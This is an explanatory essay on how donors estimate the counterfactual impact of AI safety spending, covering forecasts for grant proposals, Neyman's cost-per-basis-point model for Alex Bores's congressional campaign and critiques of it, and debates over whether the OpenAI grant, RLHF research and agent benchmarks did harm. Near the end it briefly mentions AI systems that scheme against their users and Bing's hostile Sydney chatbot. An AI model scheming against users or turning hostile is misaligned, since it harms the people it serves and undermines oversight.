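Open Philanthropy's predictions cover what will happen after a grant but not what would have happened without it. FutureSearch forecast both for its 18 AI safety proposals. It estimated that 120 to 130 politicians already counted towards ControlAI's milestone of 250 by the end of 2028, so ControlAI would need about four new signatures a month. FutureSearch put the chance of reaching the milestone without a donation at 39%, allowing for other funders stepping in. It forecast that $1 million would raise that chance by 31 percentage points, which is its estimate of the donation's counterfactual impact on the milestone. It forecast about half of that increase for $250,000.

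FutureSearch sorted the proposals by this difference but warned that the order does not show which are most worthy. The last column below shows the difference divided by the donation amount.

| Proposal | Milestone by the end of 2028 | Donation | Chance without | Chance with | Points per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 politicians sign its statements | $1m | 39% | 70% | 3.1 |
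| Apart Research | Two outside safety groups build on or cite its new research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 2.7 |
| AI Safety Camp | Recognised safety groups adopt two of its projects' results | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or government institutes document using its tools | $1.96m | 21% | 31% | 0.5 |
| PauseAI US | Ten members of Congress sign its letter | $450,000 | 7% | 15% | 1.8 |
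| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 |

AI Safety Camp does best per dollar, but the milestones are not equally hard or equally valuable. If the camp's milestone had required three adoptions instead of two, its chances of reaching it would have been lower both with and without the donation, even though its work would have been the same. FutureSearch also left out community spaces and public-awareness projects because they did not fit its chosen kind of milestone, so their absence is not evidence about whether they are worth funding.

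A milestone can fail to track what it is meant to measure, as in the forecast for Transluce, which builds tools for examining how AI systems behave. According to FutureSearch's rationale for the forecast, many AI companies and institutes already use these tools privately but rarely name them in public reports. The donation would raise the chance of success mainly by paying for efforts to change what companies disclose. Transluce could therefore reach the milestone without any increase in the use of its tools, and even universal use would not guarantee reaching it.

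The forecasts are uncertain by about as much as the donations are expected to change them. When FutureSearch gave Claude the same question about ControlAI, Claude estimated a 55% chance without a donation, compared with 39% from FutureSearch's tool, because Claude had relied on the group's own count of supporters. The two systems' forecasts for the GPAI Policy Lab differed by 17 points. For 10 of the 18 proposals, the expected gain from full funding is smaller than either gap. The gains may be more reliable than the forecasts, because an error that affects both of a system's forecasts for a proposal partly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. FutureSearch reports that the tool, which it sells, beats other AI systems on thousands of other questions.

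By 2029 a donor will know whether ControlAI reached 250 signatures, but not whether it would have done so without the money. A group of funders could test whether grants raise the chance of reaching such milestones, on average, by choosing at random which of many similar proposals to support. The average predicted increase is from 33% to 47%. Detecting it would take about 180 funded proposals and 180 unfunded ones. That would be expensive but possible, unlike a test of the effect on extinction, which would need more than a million worlds.

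Such a trial would show how a donation affects a milestone, but not whether reaching the milestone helps prevent a catastrophe. Scott Alexander faced this problem when he reviewed about $3 million of grants he had organised. In a passage quoted in *Mo Putera's Quick takes*, he wrote that getting a government to pass AI safety regulations is good but cannot count as an end result unless the regulations prevent the catastrophe.

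The missing conversion also prevents a donor from comparing one proxy with another. According to these estimates, $1 million would buy 3,300 QARYs if workshops could be repeated at the same cost, or at least 150 million weighted minutes of video, or 31 percentage points on ControlAI's milestone. Research could establish some of the exchange rates. Three people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos, and a proper survey of how researchers entered the field could give a rough number of viewer-minutes per research-year. But no survey could measure by how many basis points a research-year reduces existential risk, so anyone who extends an estimate that far has to supply the number by judgement.

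## Donations to Alex Bores's campaign: an estimate carried through to existential risk

The evaluators who counted research-years and viewing time left the donor to guess how much these lower existential risk. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Eric Neyman (2025) published his own guess and every step behind it. He estimated how many votes a donation would win Bores in his run for the US Congress, how much those votes would raise his chance of winning, and how much a win would lower existential risk. Nobody can observe how much a win lowers existential risk, but the election result could be observed on a known date.

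Alex Bores is a Democratic member of New York's state legislature and a former software engineer. He sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law on catastrophic risks from AI. The version the legislature passed covered companies that spend more than $100 million on training a model. They had to follow a safety plan, report safety incidents and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The governor signed an amended version in December 2025.

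On 20 October 2025, Bores announced that he was running for the House of Representatives in a Manhattan district. The district is heavily Democratic and the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to take the seat, so Neyman modelled only the primary. His analysis reached people who were unsure about political giving. *Coming around to political donations* is one such donor's account of reading it, talking to friends and briefly meeting Bores. According to that account, Neyman was also putting together a working group to rank political donations by how much they would improve the long-term future.

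### From dollars to votes

Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning. A small donation changes the result only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly, so the model depends on the chance of a narrow loss and the cost of gaining one more vote.

In the simplest version, the gap between the top two candidates is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, which makes a gap of less than one point a 1-in-30 chance. There were three serious candidates at the time, so Bores had a two-thirds chance of being in the top two, and then an even chance of being the one behind:

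1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%

Neyman also ran a simulation using his guesses at the vote shares: 35% for Micah Lasher, the favourite, 25% for Bores, 15% for Erik Bottcher and 25% for everyone else. The simulation gave 1.45%, the figure he used. He expected 90,000 people to vote, so 1,000 votes would be about 1.1 points. That made the chance of Bores losing by fewer than 1,000 votes 1.6%.

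He first estimated that gaining one vote takes $100 of advertising, based on experts' casual remarks and his own sense of how campaigns work. He tripled this to $300 because advertising in New York is expensive and he expected Bores to have plenty of money already. A thousand votes would then cost $300,000 and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, or about $190,000 per point.

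Neyman's estimate gives more weight to early donations. Politicians and unions prefer to endorse candidates who look able to win, and raising a lot of money early makes a candidate look that way. Political operatives told Neyman that early money is worth two to four times as much as late money. He chose the low end because operatives have a reason to make donations sound urgent. He used a factor of 2 for money given in 2025 and 2.5 for money given on launch day, when campaigns announce their first total.

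Neyman thought that Leading the Future, a super PAC, would spend more against Bores if Bores raised more, so the other adjustment took 10% off the value of a donation. A super PAC is a political group that can spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with a campaign. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

| Step | Launch day | Later in 2025 |
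|---|---|---|
| $300,000 for 1.6 points | $190,000 per point | $190,000 per point |
| Bonus for early money | about $75,000 | about $95,000 |
| Opponents' response | about $85,000 | about $105,000 |

These prices apply only to the next dollar. Neyman did not believe that $8.5 million would guarantee a win, and no single donor could have given that much, because the law limits each person to $7,000 per candidate. Half of that is for the general election, and Bores would have to return it if he lost the primary. Neyman pointed out that donors had an 80% chance of getting this half back, though it would still count towards the early fundraising totals that could impress potential endorsers.

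### From a seat in Congress to existential risk

The rest of the calculation consists of four guesses:

- Existential risk is about 5 percentage points lower if the US government's decisions on AI are generally wise than if they are generally unwise.
- Congress accounts for about 10% of the government's influence on this.
- Having Bores as a member would make Congress about 2% better on AI.
- That captures only half of his expected impact, because he might later become, say, a cabinet secretary. The total is therefore doubled.

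0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002

On this estimate, a Bores win would lower existential risk by 1 in 5,000, or 2 basis points, so raising his chance of winning by one percentage point lowers it by 0.02 basis points. At $85,000 to $105,000 per percentage point, the price is $4.25 million to $5.25 million per basis point. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that is $5 to $7 per life. The price per basis point is still 50 to 60 times the one implied by Salamon's 2009 estimate for the Singularity Institute.

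The 2% is the boldest of the four guesses. Congress has 535 voting members, so an equal share would be 0.19%. Neyman gave Bores more than ten times that because Bores might be the only member who made AI safety a priority and knew much about it. For example, Bores might get $1 billion for AI safety into a $7 trillion budget. Neyman estimated that a Bores win would add an average of about $50 million a year for research. A specialist could plausibly have ten times an ordinary member's influence on one subject, but if Bores had only an equal share, the price would be $45 million to $56 million per basis point.

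The doubling also relies heavily on unlikely events. Neyman gave Bores a 4% chance of becoming a senator, 4% of reaching the cabinet, 2% of becoming a governor and 0.2% of becoming president, which add up to about 10%. For these jobs to contribute as much as the House seat itself, they have to be worth about ten times as much as the seat on average.

Neyman also considered the risk that donating would hurt a donor's career. Political donations are public, and he believed that the federal government was illegally rejecting some job applicants who had supported Democrats. He estimated that a technical researcher who applied for a federal job would have a 10% chance of being rejected because of such a donation. For a typical researcher, who would probably never apply, he thought the good done by donating was roughly ten times the expected loss. For people who work on AI policy, he thought it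 was a close call, and he advised those seriously considering a federal job not to donate.

### Dickens checks the numbers

Michael Dickens rebuilt the part of the model that deals with the election. In *Epistemic Spot Check*, Dickens (2025) found its structure very reasonable. His main criticism was that Neyman had used single figures for uncertain inputs, and he replaced most of those figures with ranges.

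Dickens spent 15 minutes looking for studies of what a vote costs. One estimated $145 in congressional elections between 1990 and 2000. An experiment with campaign mail found one extra vote for every 12 households, but he did not believe votes could be that cheap. He kept Neyman's $300 as reasonable, but used a range whose upper quartile was ten times the lower.

Dickens was 50% confident that an extra percentage point cost between $36,000 and $380,000. Neyman's 50% range for donations on launch day was $40,000 to $170,000, which Dickens converted to $49,000 to $210,000 for donations later in 2025. The converted range is the fairer comparison. Dickens's range has nearly the same centre but is wider, with a top 11 times its bottom, compared with about 4 times for Neyman's.

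The cost of a vote affected the estimate most by far, and Dickens thought that another five to ten hours of research could produce a better figure for it. The next most important inputs were the bonus for early money and the discount for opponents' spending, which he called "completely made up". He suspected that the 10% discount was too small but had no evidence for another figure.

This is a useful check of the arithmetic and structure, but not an independent estimate, because Dickens adopted most of Neyman's inputs. His analysis also ended at the election result, so it did not check the four guesses about risk. He wrote that winning is not what donors ultimately care about, and that the cost of preventing extinction through political donations is much harder to estimate.

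### Stein-Perlman's unit

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors and had commented on Neyman's analysis before it appeared, wanted one unit for comparing very different donations. On his scale, 100 is the expected value of everything that will ever happen, and 0 is what that value would be if the Sun exploded now. Moving from 100 to 101 improves the future by 1%. A donation scores 1 if it improves the future at a rate of 1% per $5 billion. He chose $5 billion so that many decent opportunities would score between 1 and 20.

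To convert a reduction in risk into this unit, suppose there is a 40% chance that AI takes over, and that a takeover would make the future worthless. Cutting that chance by one percentage point raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 61%, a relative improvement of 1/60, or 1.7%. On these assumptions, a score of 1 corresponds to about $83 million per basis point.

In his worked example, a win for Bores improves the future by 0.25%, and $1 million raises the chance of a win by 6 percentage points:

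0.25% × 0.06 = 0.015% improvement per $1 million

A donation with a score of 1 achieves 1% ÷ 5,000 = 0.0002% per $1 million, so donating to Bores scores 0.015% ÷ 0.0002% = 75. In other examples, a new $50 million super PAC for AI safety scored 5 and additional money for AI safety nonprofits scored 1. Stein-Perlman said that some inputs were his real beliefs and others were placeholders to show the method.

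With a 40% chance of takeover, a score of 75 means about $1.1 million per basis point, less than a quarter of Neyman's price. The difference comes from the value of winning, since Stein-Perlman's figures imply a higher price than Neyman's for each percentage point of win probability, about $167,000. Stein-Perlman's improvement of 0.25% equals 15 basis points of takeover risk, compared with Neyman's 2. Some of the 0.25% might represent other benefits, such as a better future even if AI never takes over, which would narrow the gap. Still, Neyman and Stein-Perlman commented on each other's work, so strangers could easily disagree by more than a factor of 7.5.

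A score of 75 is possible even though large foundations are making grants that score 1, because foundations cannot give to candidates and individuals can give only a few thousand dollars each. Small political donations are therefore much scarcer than a foundation's grants, so Stein-Perlman applies different bars to different kinds of money.

### How errors multiply

Stein-Perlman also gave a formula for the uncertainty of a long multiplication. Express each input's 50% range as its middle value multiplied and divided by some factor q. For example, a middle value of 10 and a q of 2 give a range from 5 to 20. If the inputs are log-normal and their errors are independent, the factor for the product is

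exp(√(ln²q₁ + ln²q₂ + …))

If four inputs are each uncertain by a factor of 1.3, their product is uncertain by a factor of 1.7. This is less than the 2.9 that comes from multiplying the four factors together, because some of the errors usually cancel.

Dickens's range for the election has a factor of about 3.25. If each of Neyman's four guesses about risk had a factor of 3, an invented figure that seems modest for quantities nobody has measured, the whole chain would have a factor of 12. Half of the probability around Neyman's $5.25 million would then lie between $430,000 and $64 million per basis point, and a 90% range would run from about $12,000 to $2.3 billion.

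Knowing exactly how donations affect elections would reduce the factor only from 12 to 9. The extra research that Dickens recommended would help donors choose between candidates, but most of the uncertainty about existential risk would remain.

Errors that all point the same way are worse. A person who admires a candidate may overestimate his chances, his influence in Congress and his prospects of promotion. If all five parts of this example are too optimistic by their full factors, the true price is 263 times higher (3.25 × 3⁴), or $1.4 billion per basis point. Neyman was aware of this danger and asked readers to send him any downsides he had missed, saying he feared that people would be more reluctant to share arguments against donating than arguments in favour.

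A donation can still be a good bet when the estimate of its impact has a wide range. If each input is an unbiased estimate and the errors are independent, the product of the inputs is unbiased too. The reasons to lower the estimate are shrinkage and the optimizer's curse, since Neyman searched many political opportunities and picked the one that looked best.

Comparisons between candidates are more reliable because the same guesses about the government and Congress affect them all. Neyman thought a couple of other candidates were worse choices than Bores by a factor of 2 to 10. If each campaign's price were as uncertain as Dickens's range implies, with independent errors and everything else cancelling out, Bores would be the better choice in 61% to 82% of cases.

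### What price should a donor accept?

Whether $5 million per basis point is cheap depends on what else the money could buy. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, collected the prices people had proposed and added some of his own. SoGive commissioned the work a few years before he published it.

He thinks people have often confused what a basis point is worth with what a donor should pay for it. He once worked out that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him because they improved his mood and productivity so much. But it would be foolish for him to pay $6,000 when excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a basis point might be worth billions of dollars in lives saved, but a donor should not pay billions if somebody can supply one for $50 million.

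Sempere's most demanding bar is the price per basis point at which the field's donors could eliminate all the risk by spending all their money. He put their money at $3 billion to $15 billion and the total risk at 7% to 30%, which gives an average of $5.4 million per basis point. A project that reduces risk for less than this deserves enthusiastic funding. To set an upper limit, he imagined a project that employed up to 100 million people for decades to bring a risk of 100% down to zero. He advised donors never to pay more per basis point than such a project would cost.

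| Bar | Price per basis point | What it is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, demanding bar | $5.4 million | All the field's money removing all the risk |
| Sempere, technical research | about $27 million | A guess at what the field has achieved so far |
| Stein-Perlman, score of 1 | $83 million | Additional money for AI safety nonprofits |
| Linch Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Gut feeling about the grants on offer in 2021 |
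| Sempere, upper limit | about $3 billion | The largest effort humanity could make |
| Khorton, a forum user | $3.5 billion | The cost of saving the same number of living people |
| Open Philanthropy | $20 billion | Doing better than global health and development grants |
| Sempere's earlier answer | over $70 billion | Also the cost of saving lives by other means |

The highest price is about 13,000 times the lowest. Much of that gap exists because people were asking different questions, but even among those asking what AI safety money can buy, the prices range from $5.4 million to $1 billion.

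It is as easy to make mistakes in converting estimates as in producing them. Sempere reported that a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, on its default settings, gives a 0.6% reduction in existential risk for $8 billion to $20 billion. He converted this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

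Neyman's estimate barely meets even the $5.4 million bar. If Bores had only an ordinary member's share of influence, the donation would fail that bar and probably the one for technical research, but would still meet Zhang's. If every guess was too optimistic and the figure is $1.4 billion, the donation would fail Zhang's bar too, but still beat the $3.5 billion that represents saving lives by other means. The estimate therefore gives a donor who accepts this kind of reasoning a fairly stable answer when choosing between Bores and malaria nets, but is much less useful for choosing between Bores and an alignment research group.

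### What had changed by April

Two months before the vote, in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman (2026) raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30%, the same as in prediction markets. He also thought a loss by fewer than 1,000 votes was about 1.5 times as likely as he had before.

However, money now bought fewer votes. Bores had raised more than Neyman expected and outside groups were spending far more, so Neyman thought $3,500 would win about five votes instead of twelve, at $700 a vote. The bonus for early donations was also gone, because the campaign would not publish any more fundraising totals before the primary. Donating $3,500 now raised Bores's chances by a little over 0.01 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $300,000 per percentage point. If a win was still worth 2 basis points, that came to about $15 million per basis point, three times what it had been.

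A reader noticed that the October figures implied 0.04 points for the same donation, and Neyman expanded a footnote to explain the change. He had also come to think that a win would do more good than he first estimated, partly because the campaign had made Bores a recognised voice on AI, but he did not give a new number for this.

Neyman's October estimate took off 10% for provoking the super PAC Leading the Future, but this adjustment may have had the wrong sign. The super PAC named Bores its top target in November and had spent about $2.5 million on attack advertisements by April. Neyman believed the attacks had improved Bores's chances, because journalists and podcast hosts wanted to know why AI billionaires were trying to stop him. If that is right, Neyman should have added something for provoking the super PAC instead of subtracting.

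### The primary

Lasher won the primary on 23 June 2026 with 39.1% of the vote to Bores's 35%. Groups supporting Bores spent $19.26 million and Leading the Future spent $8.15 million against him, according to official figures cited in AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Anthropic partly funded the groups on Bores's side. *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) puts all outside spending at more than $39 million, including $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg in support of Lasher.

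Neither Neyman nor Dickens appears to have published a review of the estimate since the vote. Bores's loss is weak evidence against it. A loss had a 70% chance according to someone who gave him a 30% chance of winning, and a 95% chance according to someone who gave him 5%, so the result should shift the odds between these two views by a factor of only 1.4.

Donors had discussed this problem in 2022, after Carrick Flynn, a candidate whom many effective altruists supported, lost an Oregon primary 38% to 19%. In *Shouldn't we know better than to update in retrospect*, one participant argued that a single, highly uncertain result was no reason to rethink such donations. The critic who had started the discussion agreed, but was concerned about how the community had reached its decision. A group could check its calibration by publishing forecasts for 50 races, of which Bores's would be one.

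The margin is more informative. Bores finished second, 4.1 points behind. If 90,000 people voted, the gap was about 3,700 votes, so a few more donations of $3,500 would not have changed the result. Neyman had allowed for gaps of up to 30 points. Someone who expected a gap of no more than 10 points would have given three times as much probability to a gap of this size, and would have valued a donation in October three times as highly. The result suggests that Neyman was, if anything, too pessimistic on this input.

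It also shows that votes cannot have stayed at $300 each. At that price, the $19.26 million that outside groups spent in support of Bores would have bought 64,000 votes, about twice what he would have received with 35% of a turnout of 90,000. Even at $700 a vote, that money would account for nearly all of his votes. This does not contradict Neyman, who had expected returns to diminish and super PACs to get less for their money than campaigns do. It also does not show what an early donation achieved, because nobody saw the same race without one. A campaign could measure part of this by mailing a random half of its target households and comparing turnout, though secret ballots would hide how those households voted.

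The four guesses about existential risk have not changed since October 2025. If Bores had won, donors could at least have counted the bills he sponsored and the money he secured for AI safety. They may instead learn something from how Lasher acts in office, since the benefit of electing Bores depends on how much the two would have differed. Fortune (2026) reported that Lasher promised on election night to take his cues from neither of the big AI companies involved. He takes office in January 2027, and his votes on AI will be public.

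Neyman's October calculation gave little weight to the effects of a defeat, although he thought defeat was the most likely outcome. He expected a defeat to boost the super PAC's reputation, but treated this only as a minor reason to raise his discount for opponents' spending from 8.5% to about 10%. By April he believed that Leading the Future's real aim was to claim credit for Bores's defeat and frighten other legislators away from regulating AI, and friends in Washington told him it was working. AInauten drew nearly the opposite lesson from the result, arguing that the attacks had made Bores prominent enough to come close to winning. Donations that kept him competitive may therefore have encouraged other legislators to regulate AI or helped to deter them.

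## The OpenAI grant of 2017 and work that may have made things worse

Donors who backed Alex Bores cannot tell whether his campaign encouraged other legislators or frightened them off, so they are unsure whether their donations did good or harm overall. A donor who overestimates a benefit does less good than expected, but one who mistakes harm for benefit has paid to make things worse. People have argued for years about whether the $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI in 2017, five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, did good or harm.

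### A seat on the board

OpenAI, a nonprofit founded in 2015, had approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) responded with its own proposal to give $10 million a year for three years in general support and have Karnofsky join OpenAI's board. He and one other board member would oversee the work on safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more alignment research.

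Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two leading groups that were openly trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably influence the outcome far more than any group that worked only on safety. OpenAI did become that influential, but this doesn't show whether helping it was good.

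The announcement discussed the danger of distributing powerful AI too widely, but not whether the money would help OpenAI build such AI sooner. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister.

Open Philanthropy planned a thorough review after three years, but does not appear to have published one. In January 2023 Karnofsky discussed the grant with Dwarkesh Patel in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been harmful, and guessed that another company in its place would have cared less about the risks. Alexander Berger, who now runs the foundation, told Ben Smith in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon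 Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026) that the foundation's early bets on AI "have aged really well". He was talking about Redwood Research and similar groups, and did not mention the OpenAI grant.

### What OpenAI would have done without the grant

The grant helped if OpenAI would have taken safety less seriously without Karnofsky on its board. Moskovitz, whose money paid for the grant, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on safety and governance. He also wrote that it is hard to show what difference any board member makes, and that he was unsure how much he could legally share. Another forum user remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the board seat had led to good changes, which she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot verify these benefits.

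One reader saw OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years as a sign that the grant had worked. Another pointed out that the 20% was of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, and that the amount used to train AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. If OpenAI's total grew at that rate, the promised amount would be 0.06% of it by 2027. It is also unclear whether the 2017 grant contributed to a promise made six years later.

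The grant did harm if it sped OpenAI up. Moskovitz thinks OpenAI would almost certainly have started without it. After rereading messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he thinks that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and created its for-profit company somewhat earlier than 2019. He hopes the grant slowed AI progress.

A commenter disagreed, comparing AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of producing an impressive model. In this analogy, $30 million would give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of success, but would raise the chance only from 95% to 96% for one that already had $300 million. Moskovitz thought this was a bad analogy, because investors also pay for smaller achievements and a good story. He noted that OpenAI's first donors had offered up to $1 billion. Because this was an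 offer rather than money already received, it doesn't show how easily OpenAI could have replaced the $30 million.

It is odd that OpenAI gave up a board seat if it hardly needed the money. Hoffman (2017) concluded in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI was getting Open Philanthropy's public backing as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Moskovitz says young organisations normally give board seats to major funders. Both may be right, and Hoffman's worry about the endorsement still applies even if, as Moskovitz says, the money mattered little.

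The endorsement could matter more than the money if it drew talented people to OpenAI. One forum user guessed that people who worked there for altruistic reasons had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years. The grant did not draw most of them there, but if it caused 1% of that effect, it brought powerful AI forward by 2 to 11 days. This user still thought the grant was quite likely the best Open Philanthropy had ever made, because of the influence it bought.

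Another exchange shows how easily the answer changes. One participant thought the grant was an excellent trade if it made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic replied that a 0.1% speed-up would probably outweigh the same 5%, but admitted that a decent counterargument could reverse that opinion. Nobody in the discussion had evidence for any of these percentages.

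### Training AI on human feedback

The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same structure, but the two sides came closer to agreeing on numbers. In RLHF, people judge an AI system's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the first system to produce answers that the second one rates highly. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, at first under Amodei. He wanted alignment researchers to have a basic method working so that they could study how it failed and build better ones. Many researchers had told him that human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical.

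OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano defended his work. He argued that it had made research on harder problems easier, and that companies could have made their products nearly as good by training models to imitate well-written answers. He also thought somebody else would soon have developed RLHF. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI, including some on early language models, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

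In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic Christiano calls Oliver argued that ChatGPT had done as much for AI progress as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano called this totally unreasonable, but then learned that Oliver was counting $200 billion to $500 billion a year as AI investment. On that count, $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano could accept. The table shows where they still disagreed.

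| | Christiano | Oliver |
|---|---|---|
| How much sooner powerful AI arrives because of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| What RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's impact | Little, since imitation would have worked about as well | At least half |

Oliver's number of weeks is higher mainly because he thought the new money went more directly into building powerful AI than most investment does. He worried even more that ChatGPT had drawn Microsoft and Google into a race, which would make regulation harder.

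Oliver later treated Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test of the second row. Its hostile replies caused a scandal in early 2023, and an outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. But the guess was unconfirmed, and Sydney could also search the web, which gave users a way to provoke it that they didn't have with ChatGPT at the time.

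If an extra year to prepare lowered existential risk by one percentage point, a figure invented for illustration, each extra week would lower it by about 2 basis points. Losing Christiano's few days would then raise the risk by about 1 basis point, and losing half of Oliver's 8 to 16 weeks would raise it by 8 to 15. The research did good overall if what people learned from it lowered the risk by more than the lost time raised it. Neither of them quantified that benefit, so even full agreement about the weeks would not have settled whether the research did more good than harm.

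Another commenter on Christiano's post thought his work on RLHF could not have been good. If others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that most research has an effect by making something happen sooner or differently, and that harms have to be weighed against benefits. His reply is correct, but the commenter had noticed a real problem, since credit and blame both depend on when RLHF would have arrived without him. If it would have arrived a year later, he gets credit for only one year of its benefits and blame for only one year of its harms. Oliver complained that researchers had told him both that their work on RLHF mattered and that others would have done it anyway.

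### Safety grants for measuring AI agents

*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants?* (defun, 2024) raised the objection against a much more ordinary kind of grant. Open Philanthropy was paying for benchmarks, or standard tests, of how well AI agents do real work, and defun pointed out that at least two grants had gone to professors who were building such agents themselves. Princeton University received $1,045,620 for a test of software engineering, and Carnegie Mellon University received $547,452 for a test of office work on the web. A co-founder of a company that was developing a software agent led the Carnegie Mellon project.

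These grants were part of a programme that Open Philanthropy closed in July 2024 after giving $25 million. The following February, it opened another for tests of AI capabilities. By one reader's count, tests and evaluations received two thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety funding in 2024.

Open Philanthropy had anticipated the objection. One of its staff had told applicants that they might need to build a capable agent to show what existing models could do, but that most of the work should go into measurement.

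A commenter called Owen, replying to defun's post, argued that it can be good to pay someone for useful work even if their other work is harmful, provided the funder can check that the useful work gets done, which is possible with a benchmark. A benchmark might speed up AI by giving developers a target, but Owen expected them to find other targets just as good. He thought it would give everyone else a new way to see what AI can do.

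Unlike Christiano's defence of RLHF, Owen's argument gives a reason why the harm might be easier to replace than the benefit. It is plausible, because companies can build private tests to train against, and the public learns nothing from them. Owen was still mildly sceptical of the grants. He suspected that most projects of this kind disappoint, so he doubted the size of the benefit rather than its sign.

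### Did the safety movement start the race?

The broadest version of the charge covers everyone who warned about AI. In 2026 a former journalist who now works at Coefficient Giving wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had been wrong in 2015 to think AI risk was a distraction from helping the poor. One reader agreed that those who warned about AI had been right about how fast it would improve, but doubted that they had made it safer. The reader argued that companies want reliable products, so they would have paid for much of the same research anyway.

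Another participant suggested a more serious criticism, that the movement may have started the AI race earlier and sped it up by getting future company leaders excited about powerful AI, making introductions for DeepMind's founders and helping OpenAI to start. The participant had not studied the history closely enough to say whether it had. Defenders listed government safety institutes, independent testing groups and training programmes that the movement had helped to create. A reader pointed out that these were all intermediate steps, and the doubt was whether such steps had lowered the risk.

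Again, the answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Christiano noted in 2023 that Google researchers with no special interest in safety invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That suggests the race would have happened anyway. But he also credited OpenAI with showing how to train transformers on large amounts of text, and OpenAI might have been weaker, or not have existed, if nobody had worried about AI. Even if the movement started the race, a donor in 2026 cannot undo that by withholding money from safety research.

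### Karnofsky's odds

In October 2025 Karnofsky, who by then worked at Anthropic, discussed this kind of doubt in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. Rob Wiblin asked him whether well-defined safety projects were perhaps 60% likely to do good and 40% likely to do harm or nothing, or more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought 60 to 40 could be reasonable for people with modest aims, but that the odds were worse than 51 to 49 for those trying to improve the whole future of humanity. The more considerations people learn about, he said, "the more it's going to be like 50+ε%", where ε is a very small positive number.

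*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* paraphrased this as a 49% chance that he is making things worse, and gave the full quotation in a footnote. He never gave that figure. His "50+ε%" was the chance of doing good, and Wiblin's question had grouped projects that achieve nothing with those that do harm.

Karnofsky gave examples of how alignment research could backfire. A method for catching AI systems that scheme against their users might draw researchers away from a better one, or lead companies to believe they had solved the problem. Better control over AI could also help someone who wanted to seize power. Similar doubts led Jesse Clifton to step down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025. Karnofsky thinks the same doubts would apply to malaria nets if people judged them by their effects on all future generations. Philosophers who argue for cluelessness agree.

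Suppose an action has a 51% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 49% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is

0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = +2

Lowering the chance of doing good from 51% to 49% changes the value from +2 to −2, while raising it to 52% gives +4. Increasing the possible harm from 100 units to 105 also makes the value negative, changing the original +2 to about −0.5. If the chance of doing good is 60%, the value is +20, and lowering that chance by two points still leaves +16.

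No one can judge a grant's chance of doing good to within two percentage points. A funder would need to know how nearly 4,000 projects turned out to learn from experience whether they had a 51% or a 49% chance of doing good, and it will never know the outcome of most alignment grants.

### Judging projects one at a time

Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling the number of people in every area of AI safety would be only 51% likely to help. Karnofsky agreed that the odds would be better, because random errors partly cancel out across many projects. If projects like the one in the example were independent, 2,500 of them would have about an 84% chance of doing good overall, and 10,000 would have about a 98% chance. But the projects are not independent. If speeding up AI does more harm than people think, everyone whose work makes AI more useful has made the same mistake, and adding more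 people does not cancel it out.

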